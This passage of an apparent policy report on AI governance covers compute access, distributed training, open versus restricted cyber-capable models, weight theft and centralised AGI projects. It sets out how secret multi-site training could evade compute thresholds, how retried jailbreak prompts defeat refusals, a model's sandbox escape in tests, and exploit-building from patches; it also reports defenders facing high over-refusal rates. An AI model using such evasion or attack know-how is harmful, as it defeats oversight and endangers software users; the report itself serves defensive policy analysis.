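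**Trade secrets.** Some thresholds depend on what the customer is training. The American order of 2023 set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A customer with 1,000 H100s would reach this in about three days, but many such customers would not be training on biological data. To know which customers the lower threshold covers, a provider would have to inspect their data or trust their declarations. Inspection is particularly awkward when the provider also builds models, as Google and Microsoft do, because the customer may be a rival. An independent inspector would reduce this conflict of interest but would gain access to many companies' secrets.

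**Political misuse.** A government could use a power to refuse service to whole jurisdictions as leverage in a trade dispute, and customers might lose access to computing before they could appeal. Political or commercial pressure can also stop a government from using its power. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only in November 2026.

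A law could distinguish an emergency suspension, which expires after a few days, from a permanent ban, which needs evidence and a hearing. This would keep the speed that makes cloud control useful against an attack in progress. Emergency suspensions would be less useful against slow training runs, where a week's delay matters little to the government and a customer has more to lose from a mistake.

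### Public and national computing

Identity checks narrow access to computing power, and public programmes try to widen it. They use different methods, which affect control differently.

The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. It gives researchers computing time and other resources contributed by federal agencies and companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The programme increases the number of users more than the number of suppliers. A biologist who receives cloud credits this way can do work that was previously unaffordable, but the cloud company still owns the machines and can close the account.

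The European Union's AI Factories offer start-ups and researchers time on public supercomputers. India mostly subsidises the rental of chips that approved private companies own. The table compares some of these programmes with one private cluster, using figures from 2025.

| System | AI chips | Who owns them |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | About 5,400 | Public, run by the University of Bristol |
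| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | Public, part of a European programme |
| IndiaAI Mission | Over 38,000 | Mainly private providers |
| Colossus, United States | About 200,000 | xAI |

JUPITER has about an eighth as many chips as Colossus, but it could still train large AI models. Its chips contain processors similar to the H100. At 40 percent of peak speed, it would take about 80 days to perform the 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-5. A year of computing at that speed, divided equally among 100 projects, would give each about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. In practice, much of the machine's time goes to other sciences, such as climate research.

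An allocation committee can therefore give its computing time to one national project, which could approach the 2025 frontier, or divide it among many smaller teams, which could each train a weaker model. In both cases the users depend on the committee for computing time but keep the models they train, so public computing can add holders of models even when it adds only one holder of compute.

It is also only partly independent, because all three of these public systems rely heavily on Nvidia chips. National ownership protects users from being cut off by a foreign provider, but protects them much less from a foreign government restricting the next generation of hardware. A European government can run the chips it has without American permission, but would struggle to replace them if Washington refused an export licence.

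Public computing helps defence mainly by serving organisations that cannot pay commercial prices. For example, a water company could use a public allocation to search its unusual software for flaws. An attacker could also apply, but a research proposal and a named institution give reviewers more to check than a credit card does.

### How separate sites can train one model

These controls all rest on the assumption that large-scale training needs a large data centre. In ordinary training, chips work on different pieces of data, and after every step they average the changes each has calculated for the model. The chips exchange so much information that a modern data centre links them at 400 gigabits a second or more, thousands of times the speed of a 100-megabit home connection.

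DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, lets sites work alone for many steps between exchanges. Google researchers introduced it in 2023. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ, and its own share of the data.
2. Site k trains alone for H steps and ends with new weights, θₖ.
3. It calculates its total change, Δₖ = θ − θₖ.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them to get Δ.
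5. They update the shared model, θ_new = θ − βΔ, where β sets the size of the update, and begin again from there.

The full algorithm also carries part of the previous update forward, which steadies the process. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and four sites move it to 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. The average decrease is 0.07, so if β is 1 and the sites carry nothing forward, they all start the next round at 0.93.

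In DiLoCo, each copy of the model can train for hundreds of steps between synchronisations, which cuts communication by a similar factor. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that models trained this way, with up to eight copies, predicted text as well as models trained the ordinary way. It also notes that there has been much less testing of how such models perform on practical tasks after further training.

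Compression saves more. Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, is one of the largest models that participants have trained together over the public internet. At 16 bits per parameter, sending a full set of changes over a 100-megabit connection would take 3.2 hours. Its developers compressed the changes by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality, which would cut the time to about 79 seconds. According to Rahman, the participants' machines spent 94.5 percent of their time computing.

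Working apart does reduce quality in other ways, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart while each site trains alone. If two copies settle into different good solutions, their average may be worse than either. Rahman estimates that this drift leaves 15 to 90 percent of the computing effective in the cases he modelled, with the largest losses when there are many copies and the model is small.

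Newer versions of DiLoCo address practical problems. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model's parts in turn while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a version developed at Google that tolerates hardware failures and lets sites with different chips work at their own pace. In one test, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Decoupled DiLoCo trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The model matched one trained in a single data centre, and training it took 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training over the same sites.

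That textbook suggests that countries could pool their computing in the same way without sending sensitive data to a central site. But they would have to trust one another with the model, because every DiLoCo site holds a full copy. When Google spreads training over its own regions, it remains the only company holding the model. The technique then helps a large company avoid the limits of any one power grid, and may increase its lead.

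A full copy also needs more memory than most small machines have. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, propose dividing a model into blocks that different machines train separately. In a small text experiment on one machine, their method's error was within about 3 percent of that of ordinary training. In their simulations of a slow network, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60 percent of updates arrived on time. Both authors work for the company developing the method, and they have shown training only at small scale.

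### How far distributed training weakens control

Covenant-72B learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Researchers estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token, which gives:

6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

The estimate for GPT-5 is nearly 140 times larger, so existing public runs of this kind do not yet threaten control of the frontier. But a rich developer could build something much bigger in secret. Rahman simulated this case, assuming that a regulator requires registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. In the simulation, the developer has up to two years and spreads its chips over smaller sites joined by 100-megabit connections.

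| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Operations, after losses from working apart | Operations that would give the same quality in one well-planned cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵, the threshold in EU law | 34 | $31 million | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-5 | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
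| 10²⁶, the threshold in Californian law | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Rahman concludes that a developer could evade all three thresholds. The last column supports a narrower conclusion, that secret distributed training looks practical up to roughly the scale of GPT-4 and very wasteful above it. The sites can't hold a very large model, so beyond a certain point the developer uses its extra computing to train a medium-sized one for longer than is efficient. From the GPT-4 row to the last row, the cost rises by a factor of about 42 but the useful result by a factor of only 2.7.

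These results come from simulations that extend well beyond any run researchers have completed. Rahman says his assumptions are mostly pessimistic about the evader's performance, and better ways to divide a model among sites would weaken the memory limit. But he leaves aside some human difficulties. A developer with 2,880 secret sites would need people to install and repair equipment at each, and any of those people could inform the authorities.

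Cloud providers would have trouble noticing the smaller runs. The 34 sites in the second row need 544 chips in total, fewer than the American limit for a single data centre. A customer could rent 16 chips from each of 34 companies and look like an ordinary small business to each. Checks on beneficial owners would help only if the companies reported small customers and a government combined the reports.

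Open distributed runs would need rapid growth to reach the frontier. If they start with a gap of G, grow by a factor d each year, and frontier runs grow by a factor f, the time to catch up is:

t = ln G ÷ ln(d/f)

If frontier runs grow fivefold a year, distributed runs growing tenfold a year would need about seven years to close the 140-fold gap. Closing it in three years would require 26-fold annual growth. Distributed runs are only 21-fold below the fixed 10²⁵ threshold, so tenfold annual growth would reach it in about 16 months. Distributed training could therefore undermine fixed thresholds long before it produces a rival to the leading developers.

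Training spread over many sites may also combine with other trends. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) groups five trends under the acronym SHADOW: small models, hidden models, augmented models (which gain abilities after training), decentralised processes and open-weight models. It contrasts them with "Big Compute", the assumption that dangerous models need large, visible clusters. Under that assumption, regulators can use training compute to anticipate a model's abilities.

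Kembery's argument depends heavily on efficiency gains. He cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given language ability halves every 8.4 months, or improves about 2.7 times a year (plausible range 1.9 to 4.8). From a separate projection that costs will fall a thousandfold over five years, he infers that matching the best models of 2024 might cost as much as a family car in 2029. Without cheaper chips, efficiency would have to improve about fourfold every year to meet that projection, which is near the top of the range. He accepts that progress in small models may level off.

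Rahman's results support part of this account. Distributed training makes hardware harder to find and thresholds less useful as a warning, because the regulator may never learn of a run. It has done much less to increase the number of organisations at the frontier, where costs remain in the billions.

To detect secret runs, Rahman recommends tracking chips, examining companies' accounts and protecting whistleblowers. He also wants registration to depend on a cluster's memory as well as its speed, since older chips with plenty of memory are often the cheapest way to evade a limit on speed alone. But in his simulation a 16-chip site costs about $0.8 million to $0.9 million, which many universities and medium-sized companies can afford. A register detailed enough to reveal the parts of a hidden run would therefore also have to include many of these organisations.

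## Models: restricted access and open weights

Rules on chips and data centres affect who can train a powerful model. After training, the developer decides who may use the model and how much control to keep. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains that a developer offering a model only through its own service can refuse requests, watch for misuse, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights, it permanently loses these powers over the copies, and users can often easily reverse any training to refuse harmful requests.

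Suppose a criminal finds a way past a model's safeguards. If the model runs on the developer's service, the developer can close the account and block the same trick for everyone. If the criminal has the weights, the developer can only publish a safer version, which the criminal has no reason to install.

Many releases fall between these two cases. The table orders five from 2026 by how much control the developer kept.

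| Terms of access | Example | Who can use it | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen partners | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations at first, then about 200 | Refuse, monitor, repair and withdraw |
| Vetted professionals | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Security workers whom OpenAI approves | The same, though the model refuses much less |
| Public service with refusals | GPT-6 Astra | Paying customers | The same, across far more accounts |
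| Partners first, weights later | GLM-5.3 | Security partners for two weeks, then anyone | Everything for two weeks, then almost nothing |
| Weights soon after launch | Kimi K3 | Anyone with enough hardware | Enforce a licence in court |

On 14 August Z.AI said it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Selected security partners used the model in controlled environments during that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes this as a temporary guardrail, unlike the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require of organisations for as long as they use the most capable models.

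Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A licence can forbid certain uses, but to enforce it Moonshot would have to learn of a breach on a machine it cannot monitor and then identify someone to sue.

### Who received Mythos Preview and Astra

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave about 50 organisations access to it through a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Anthropic chose them mainly because many other organisations rely on their software, as it explains in its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its security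 requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)).

The company said it had not released the model to the public because no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. ITPro notes that some observers saw the caution as partly marketing.

In the first month, the partners reported more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated as high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla attributes the increase to both the newer model and its own better methods for steering models and filtering out false reports.

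Other software makers appear to have had a similar experience. According to Epoch AI, notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. Confidentiality agreements initially stopped partners from publishing what they found, but Anthropic lifted that restriction in May, which helps organisations outside the programme that run the same software.

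OpenAI's Daybreak programme sorts defenders into two tiers by the work they do (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general model without some of the filters that ordinary customers face. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, monitors their use, limits them to approved purposes and makes them sign legal statements. Since September it has also required individual members to log in with a physical security key.

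The Blue and Red tiers differ greatly for the most dangerous work. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent of them for ordinary users and 2.0 percent for Blue members, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members can use, completed 95.0 percent. OpenAI's staff used it to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Google has fixed at least one. The staff also found over 400 flaws in an operating system's core that could give an intruder more privileges, and are still working with others to repair them.

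Astra, OpenAI's next model, needed stricter limits. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

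OpenAI delayed Astra's release to strengthen its safeguards, then gave it to Daybreak organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version reviews and repairs code but will not write even a demonstration exploit. Only a small group of testers got the strongest functions at launch, and Daybreak Blue members were due to get them later.

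An outside evaluation by the security firm Irregular was slightly less alarming. It found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026)). OpenAI's and Irregular's findings may both be accurate, because they tested Astra against different systems and "hardened" has no agreed definition.

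Refusals alone would not protect the public version. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten differently worded requests each had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 59 percent

This overstates the risk for Astra, because OpenAI has other filters and can suspend an account after a few suspicious failures. Nobody can suspend a user who runs a model on a private machine. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's test tasks, but the testers repeated them until it complied.

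### The 32-step network attack

AISI uses a simulation called "The Last Ones" to measure whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens.

The results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, except those for Kimi K3, which come from TechInformed. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval for each model's success rate, assuming independent attempts. The intervals are wide because they are based on only ten attempts.

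| Model | Weights | Attempts completed | Range for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | Closed | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Closed | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1 of 10 | 0–45% |

The ranges overlap too much for completed attempts alone to show that Kimi K3 is weaker than the first version of Mythos Preview. Other tests provide better evidence that it is. A 2026 joint assessment by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models at both developing exploits and attacking the network. The average number of steps is also more informative than the number of completed attempts. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged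 16.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because no staff or software defended it and setting off an alarm had no consequences for the model. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can take over at least small, weakly defended networks once it is inside, but cannot say whether it could defeat good defences. However, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

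A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. AISI put the cost of one attempt at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. If an attempt cost $50 and one in ten succeeded, each takeover would cost about $500 on average, provided the failures did not alert anyone.

GPT-5.5's results also show that one developer's restrictions are not enough to limit access to strong cyber capabilities. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* cites AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to one model family. If any developer with a similar model had published its weights, Anthropic's restrictions would have given defenders no further time.

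### How far open models lag behind

Restricted access gives defenders time until a comparable open model appears. Researchers measure this delay, called the open-weight lag, by taking an open model's score, finding the earliest closed model with a similar score, and counting the months between their releases.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and in network simulations. On the short tasks it matched Opus 4.6 and another closed model released four months earlier, but in the simulations it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates that GLM-5.2 lags closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It is less confident in the seven-month figure because it has few network simulations, and a model may get stuck in them for lack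 of persistence rather than skill.

Epoch AI compares models using indices that combine many benchmarks. On its general index, the best open models have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. That gap is 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind as of October.

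These estimates could be wrong in either direction. AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It may also be longer, because developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. According to the same analysis, private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may reduce the models' performance.

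A single benchmark can be especially misleading. Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That result alone would suggest there is no lag.

The lag is also based on open models that have already caught up, and AISI warns that it does not predict when one will match the sudden improvement in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 is partial evidence on the timing. It completed the same simulated attack, though only once in ten attempts, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

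### How much time repairs leave

With repair time counted from discovery to deployment, defenders have this margin:

margin = open-weight lag − repair time

If open-weight models match restricted ones after four to seven months, defenders who need three months for repairs will finish one to four months before attackers can download an equally capable model. If repairs take six months, defenders could finish anywhere from one month before that point to two months after it.

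Organisations that joined Glasswing in June started eight weeks after the first partners. Assuming the same lag, they had about two to five months, so if repairs took three months, they would finish somewhere between one month late and two months early.

Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch. Software companies customarily wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing details, to give users time to install it. Together these periods come to about two months, which would leave a margin of two to five months. The margin could be smaller, because the two-week average would be too low if it covered only completed repairs, and the 45-day wait is a convention that doesn't measure when users update.

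The backlog of flaws waiting to be reported or patched is a bigger problem. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. The model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched only 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

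If the maintainers could repair 75 serious flaws a month, the 455 they already knew about would take six months. The 827 still to come would extend this to 17 months, even if each repair took only two weeks of work. The actual rate may be higher. Anthropic says it was still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs, and that its count probably missed some patches. Companies repairing their own code were faster, using Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws of various kinds in three weeks.

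Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. For this reason, Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix. Finding flaws from patches and exploiting them used to require scarce specialists. In tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches and produced 8 full attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows.

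Open models can now also turn software repairs into working exploits. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had done this with Firefox repairs for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the repairs in its source code but had not yet sent them to users. The delay before open-weight models catch up offers no protection for flaws like these, because the attacker already has a good enough model. Protection depends on how quickly users get the update after the repair becomes visible. Z.AI waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3, but Anthropic took that long on average to write one patch, which left no time to install it.

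Mozilla is still optimistic, and says in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". This would be true if software contained few enough flaws for good tools to find nearly all of them. We can't tell from the 271 flaws in one Firefox release, because Mozilla may have found almost all there were, or there may be far more than earlier tools suggested. It would be better evidence if a stronger model searched the repaired browser and found very little.

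### Toner's case for using the interval

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at CSET, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that governments should use the time before a dangerous AI capability spreads to prepare society, instead of trying to make that time last indefinitely. She calls this time an "adaptation buffer". As training gets cheaper, more people can build the capability, so keeping it from all of them would require increasingly intrusive control over computers and research.

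Glasswing and Daybreak put this idea into practice. They show that defenders can use even a short interval well, but that early access to a model does not provide enough people to repair the flaws it finds. In the margin above, cutting repair time by two weeks helps as much as adding two weeks to the lag, and it requires no control over anyone else's model. Paying open-source maintainers could therefore do as much good as delaying a release.

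The main weakness of Toner's approach is that nobody has to use the interval to improve their defences. A hospital may lack staff to install updates, and a company may prefer to spend its money elsewhere.

### The case for publishing weights and the case against

A defender with a local copy can examine confidential data without sending it to another company. AISI also mentions that users can adapt an open model to a particular task and rely on it for years, because the developer cannot change or discontinue it. Outside researchers can study the weights directly, which some kinds of safety research require. Open models are also cheap. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models always solved.

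Not needing the developer's permission matters most when filters block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates from frontier models, because a request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Vetting can solve the refusal problem for organisations that apply in time, but a company that has just discovered an intruder cannot wait for approval.

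Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The AI safety researcher Henry Papadatos considers this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics within a week, while a hospital needs longer to change its defences. They disagree mainly about how quickly defences can be installed. Delangue's argument applies to a cloud service that can protect all its customers at once, while Papadatos's applies to organisations that update slowly.

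The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that a developer cannot take them back if the model proves dangerous, whereas it can still release a restricted model later if it proves safe. The people most likely to remove a published model's safeguards are also those who want to misuse it. A developer therefore has to judge before publication what people might do with the model over several years, including after they have trained it further.

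In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by marginal risk, the harm that a model adds to what people could already do with closed models or other tools such as web search. An assessor names a specific threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added harm, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainty. They applied this test to earlier research on several kinds of misuse and found that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, also used marginal risk, and advised the government to monitor open models but not yet restrict them.

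In 2024 researchers had little to measure, but in 2026 they can compare an open model's attacks with those of closed models and people. Epoch AI's Firefox result identifies a specific threat and gives a price of about $1,000 per exploit. To complete the test, an assessor would also need to know what a human specialist would charge for the same exploit, and how likely a closed model's developer would be to notice and stop the work.

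The result of the test depends on what the assessor compares a model with. If five successive open models each cut the cost of an attack by a third, each would seem to add only modest risk compared with the one before, but together they would cut the cost by 87 percent. Assessors can avoid missing this cumulative effect by also comparing every release with what was available on a fixed date, such as the day before the first of the five came out.

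### Stolen weights

A developer can also lose control of a model without publishing it. If thieves copy the weights, the developer may never find out, and neither defenders nor the government would know how many parties had copies.

Theft of a model can be worse for defence than publication. When a developer publishes a model, defenders can download it too and know what to prepare for. After a secret theft, only the thieves and the model's authorised users have it. Theft also shortens the head start that defenders get from early access. If repairs take three months and someone steals the weights one month after the first defenders get access, attackers have the model two months before the repairs are complete.

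The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte. Someone could copy them out over a connection of one gigabit a second in about two hours and 15 minutes. Limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits a second would lengthen this to more than nine days, giving security staff more time to notice. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and describes five levels of security, the highest designed to withstand the most capable states.

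Restricted access creates the risk that attackers will steal partners' accounts, which OpenAI's physical security keys address. This risk is smaller than that of stolen weights, because a developer can close a stolen account but cannot retrieve stolen weights. Fewer developers would mean fewer places to attack, though each would be a more valuable target.

Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the stronger one's answers. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that in April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government could sanction Chinese companies found guilty of it.

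Distillation may work less well for cyberattack skills, because a model that refuses to write exploits gives developers who copy it few examples to train on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits. If so, restricting a model's most dangerous functions keeps out direct users and also makes open-weight models take longer to catch up.

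### Government positions in late 2026

The American government supports open weights but is uneasy about the Chinese companies that lead the field. A White House official told Reuters on 24 November that the Trump administration had long had a policy of "strong support" for open-weight models (The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*). The administration sees them as a cheaper and more dependable option for start-ups than paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

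The companies' positions match their business interests. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote to the government earlier in the year to warn against "premature restrictions", and Microsoft and Palantir signed his letter. Nvidia can sell more chips if more people run their own models. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that sufficiently capable open models could help people to develop biological weapons. These commercial motives don't make either side's argument wrong, but they are a reason to prefer independent tests.

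In August the White House planned to exempt open models from its voluntary review of advanced AI, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. The exemption spares smaller developers some cost, and open models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones. But it also excludes the models for which review before release matters most, because their developers, unlike those of closed models, cannot fix a problem after release.

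By November, officials were discussing whether to make American companies publicly disclose that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The plan would discourage the use of these models without banning them, and it was unclear how much support it had. Two Republican House committee chairmen have also been investigating companies that use Chinese models.

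The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a bargain to encourage American alternatives to Chinese open models. Laboratories would receive protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, as well as protection against theft of their models. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once independent evaluators had checked the risks. The institute accepts that few models may be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. Its proposal would let leading developers work together more closely and give everyone else more control over the models they use.

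Britain has concentrated on testing and preparation. AISI says that no current method guarantees the safety of an open model, but that developers could reduce the risk by combining better training, safeguards, audits and staged access. The National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences. The European Union goes further with its AI Act, which exempts open-source developers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of those models must assess and reduce the risks whether or not they publish the weights.

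## One national or international AI project, or several

Licences, access programmes and open-weight releases all leave several developers at the frontier. A government could instead put all frontier development into one project, which is the most centralising policy in the ranking. Supporters usually want such a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work.

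The form of the project determines who would control it. In a state-run national project, a government runs the laboratory and bans private rivals. In a merger under state direction, companies pool their chips and staff and stay privately owned, but officials set the goals. In an international project, several governments share control.

An American president might be able to force something close to a merger under existing law. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the government control the distribution of scarce goods and services and compel companies to accept defence contracts. If the government claimed most of the country's AI chips for one project, nobody else could train a frontier model, even though the government hadn't nationalised any company. She adds that it is disputed whether this would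 work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar compare one Western project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, revised March 2025). They consider racing within the West, racing with China, concentration of power and security against theft.

### Racing at home and with China

A merger would remove companies' reason to neglect safety to keep up with each other, but Davidson and Hadshar think the benefit may be small. They conclude that one project would reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside it can still race each other and regulation can restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, since companies may examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or make safer products for customers who can tell the difference.

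Recent events suggest that rivals can agree to restrain themselves without merging. After the attack on Hugging Face, over 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter asking the industry to slow down. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, reports that the heads of rival companies backed a similar appeal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei within days, and that developers then agreed in a White House accord to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that fell behind could stop complying.

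The effect on racing with China depends mainly on the size of the American lead. A larger lead would give the United States more time to pause when AI begins to surpass human abilities, which is when Davidson and Hadshar think safety work matters most. Pooling chips could therefore reduce racing later by speeding up American development now. But other effects could shrink the lead:

new lead = old lead + time the US saves − time the US loses − time China saves

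Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose that pooling chips sped up the United States by four months, but bureaucracy and lost innovation slowed it by two, and China gained three by centralising in response. The American lead would fall to six months.

China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Even with a larger lead, a government that had justified the project by the need to beat China might find it politically hard to pause. Davidson and Hadshar call the overall effect unclear, but their best guess is that racing with China would intensify.

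### Attack surface by number and by size

Merging projects changes their attack surface, meaning all the places where an intruder could get in. Part of it grows with the number of projects, because each has its own security systems. Another part grows with total size, because every additional employee or building gives an intruder another opportunity. A simple version of this point is:

attack surface = (a × number of projects) + (b × total staff)

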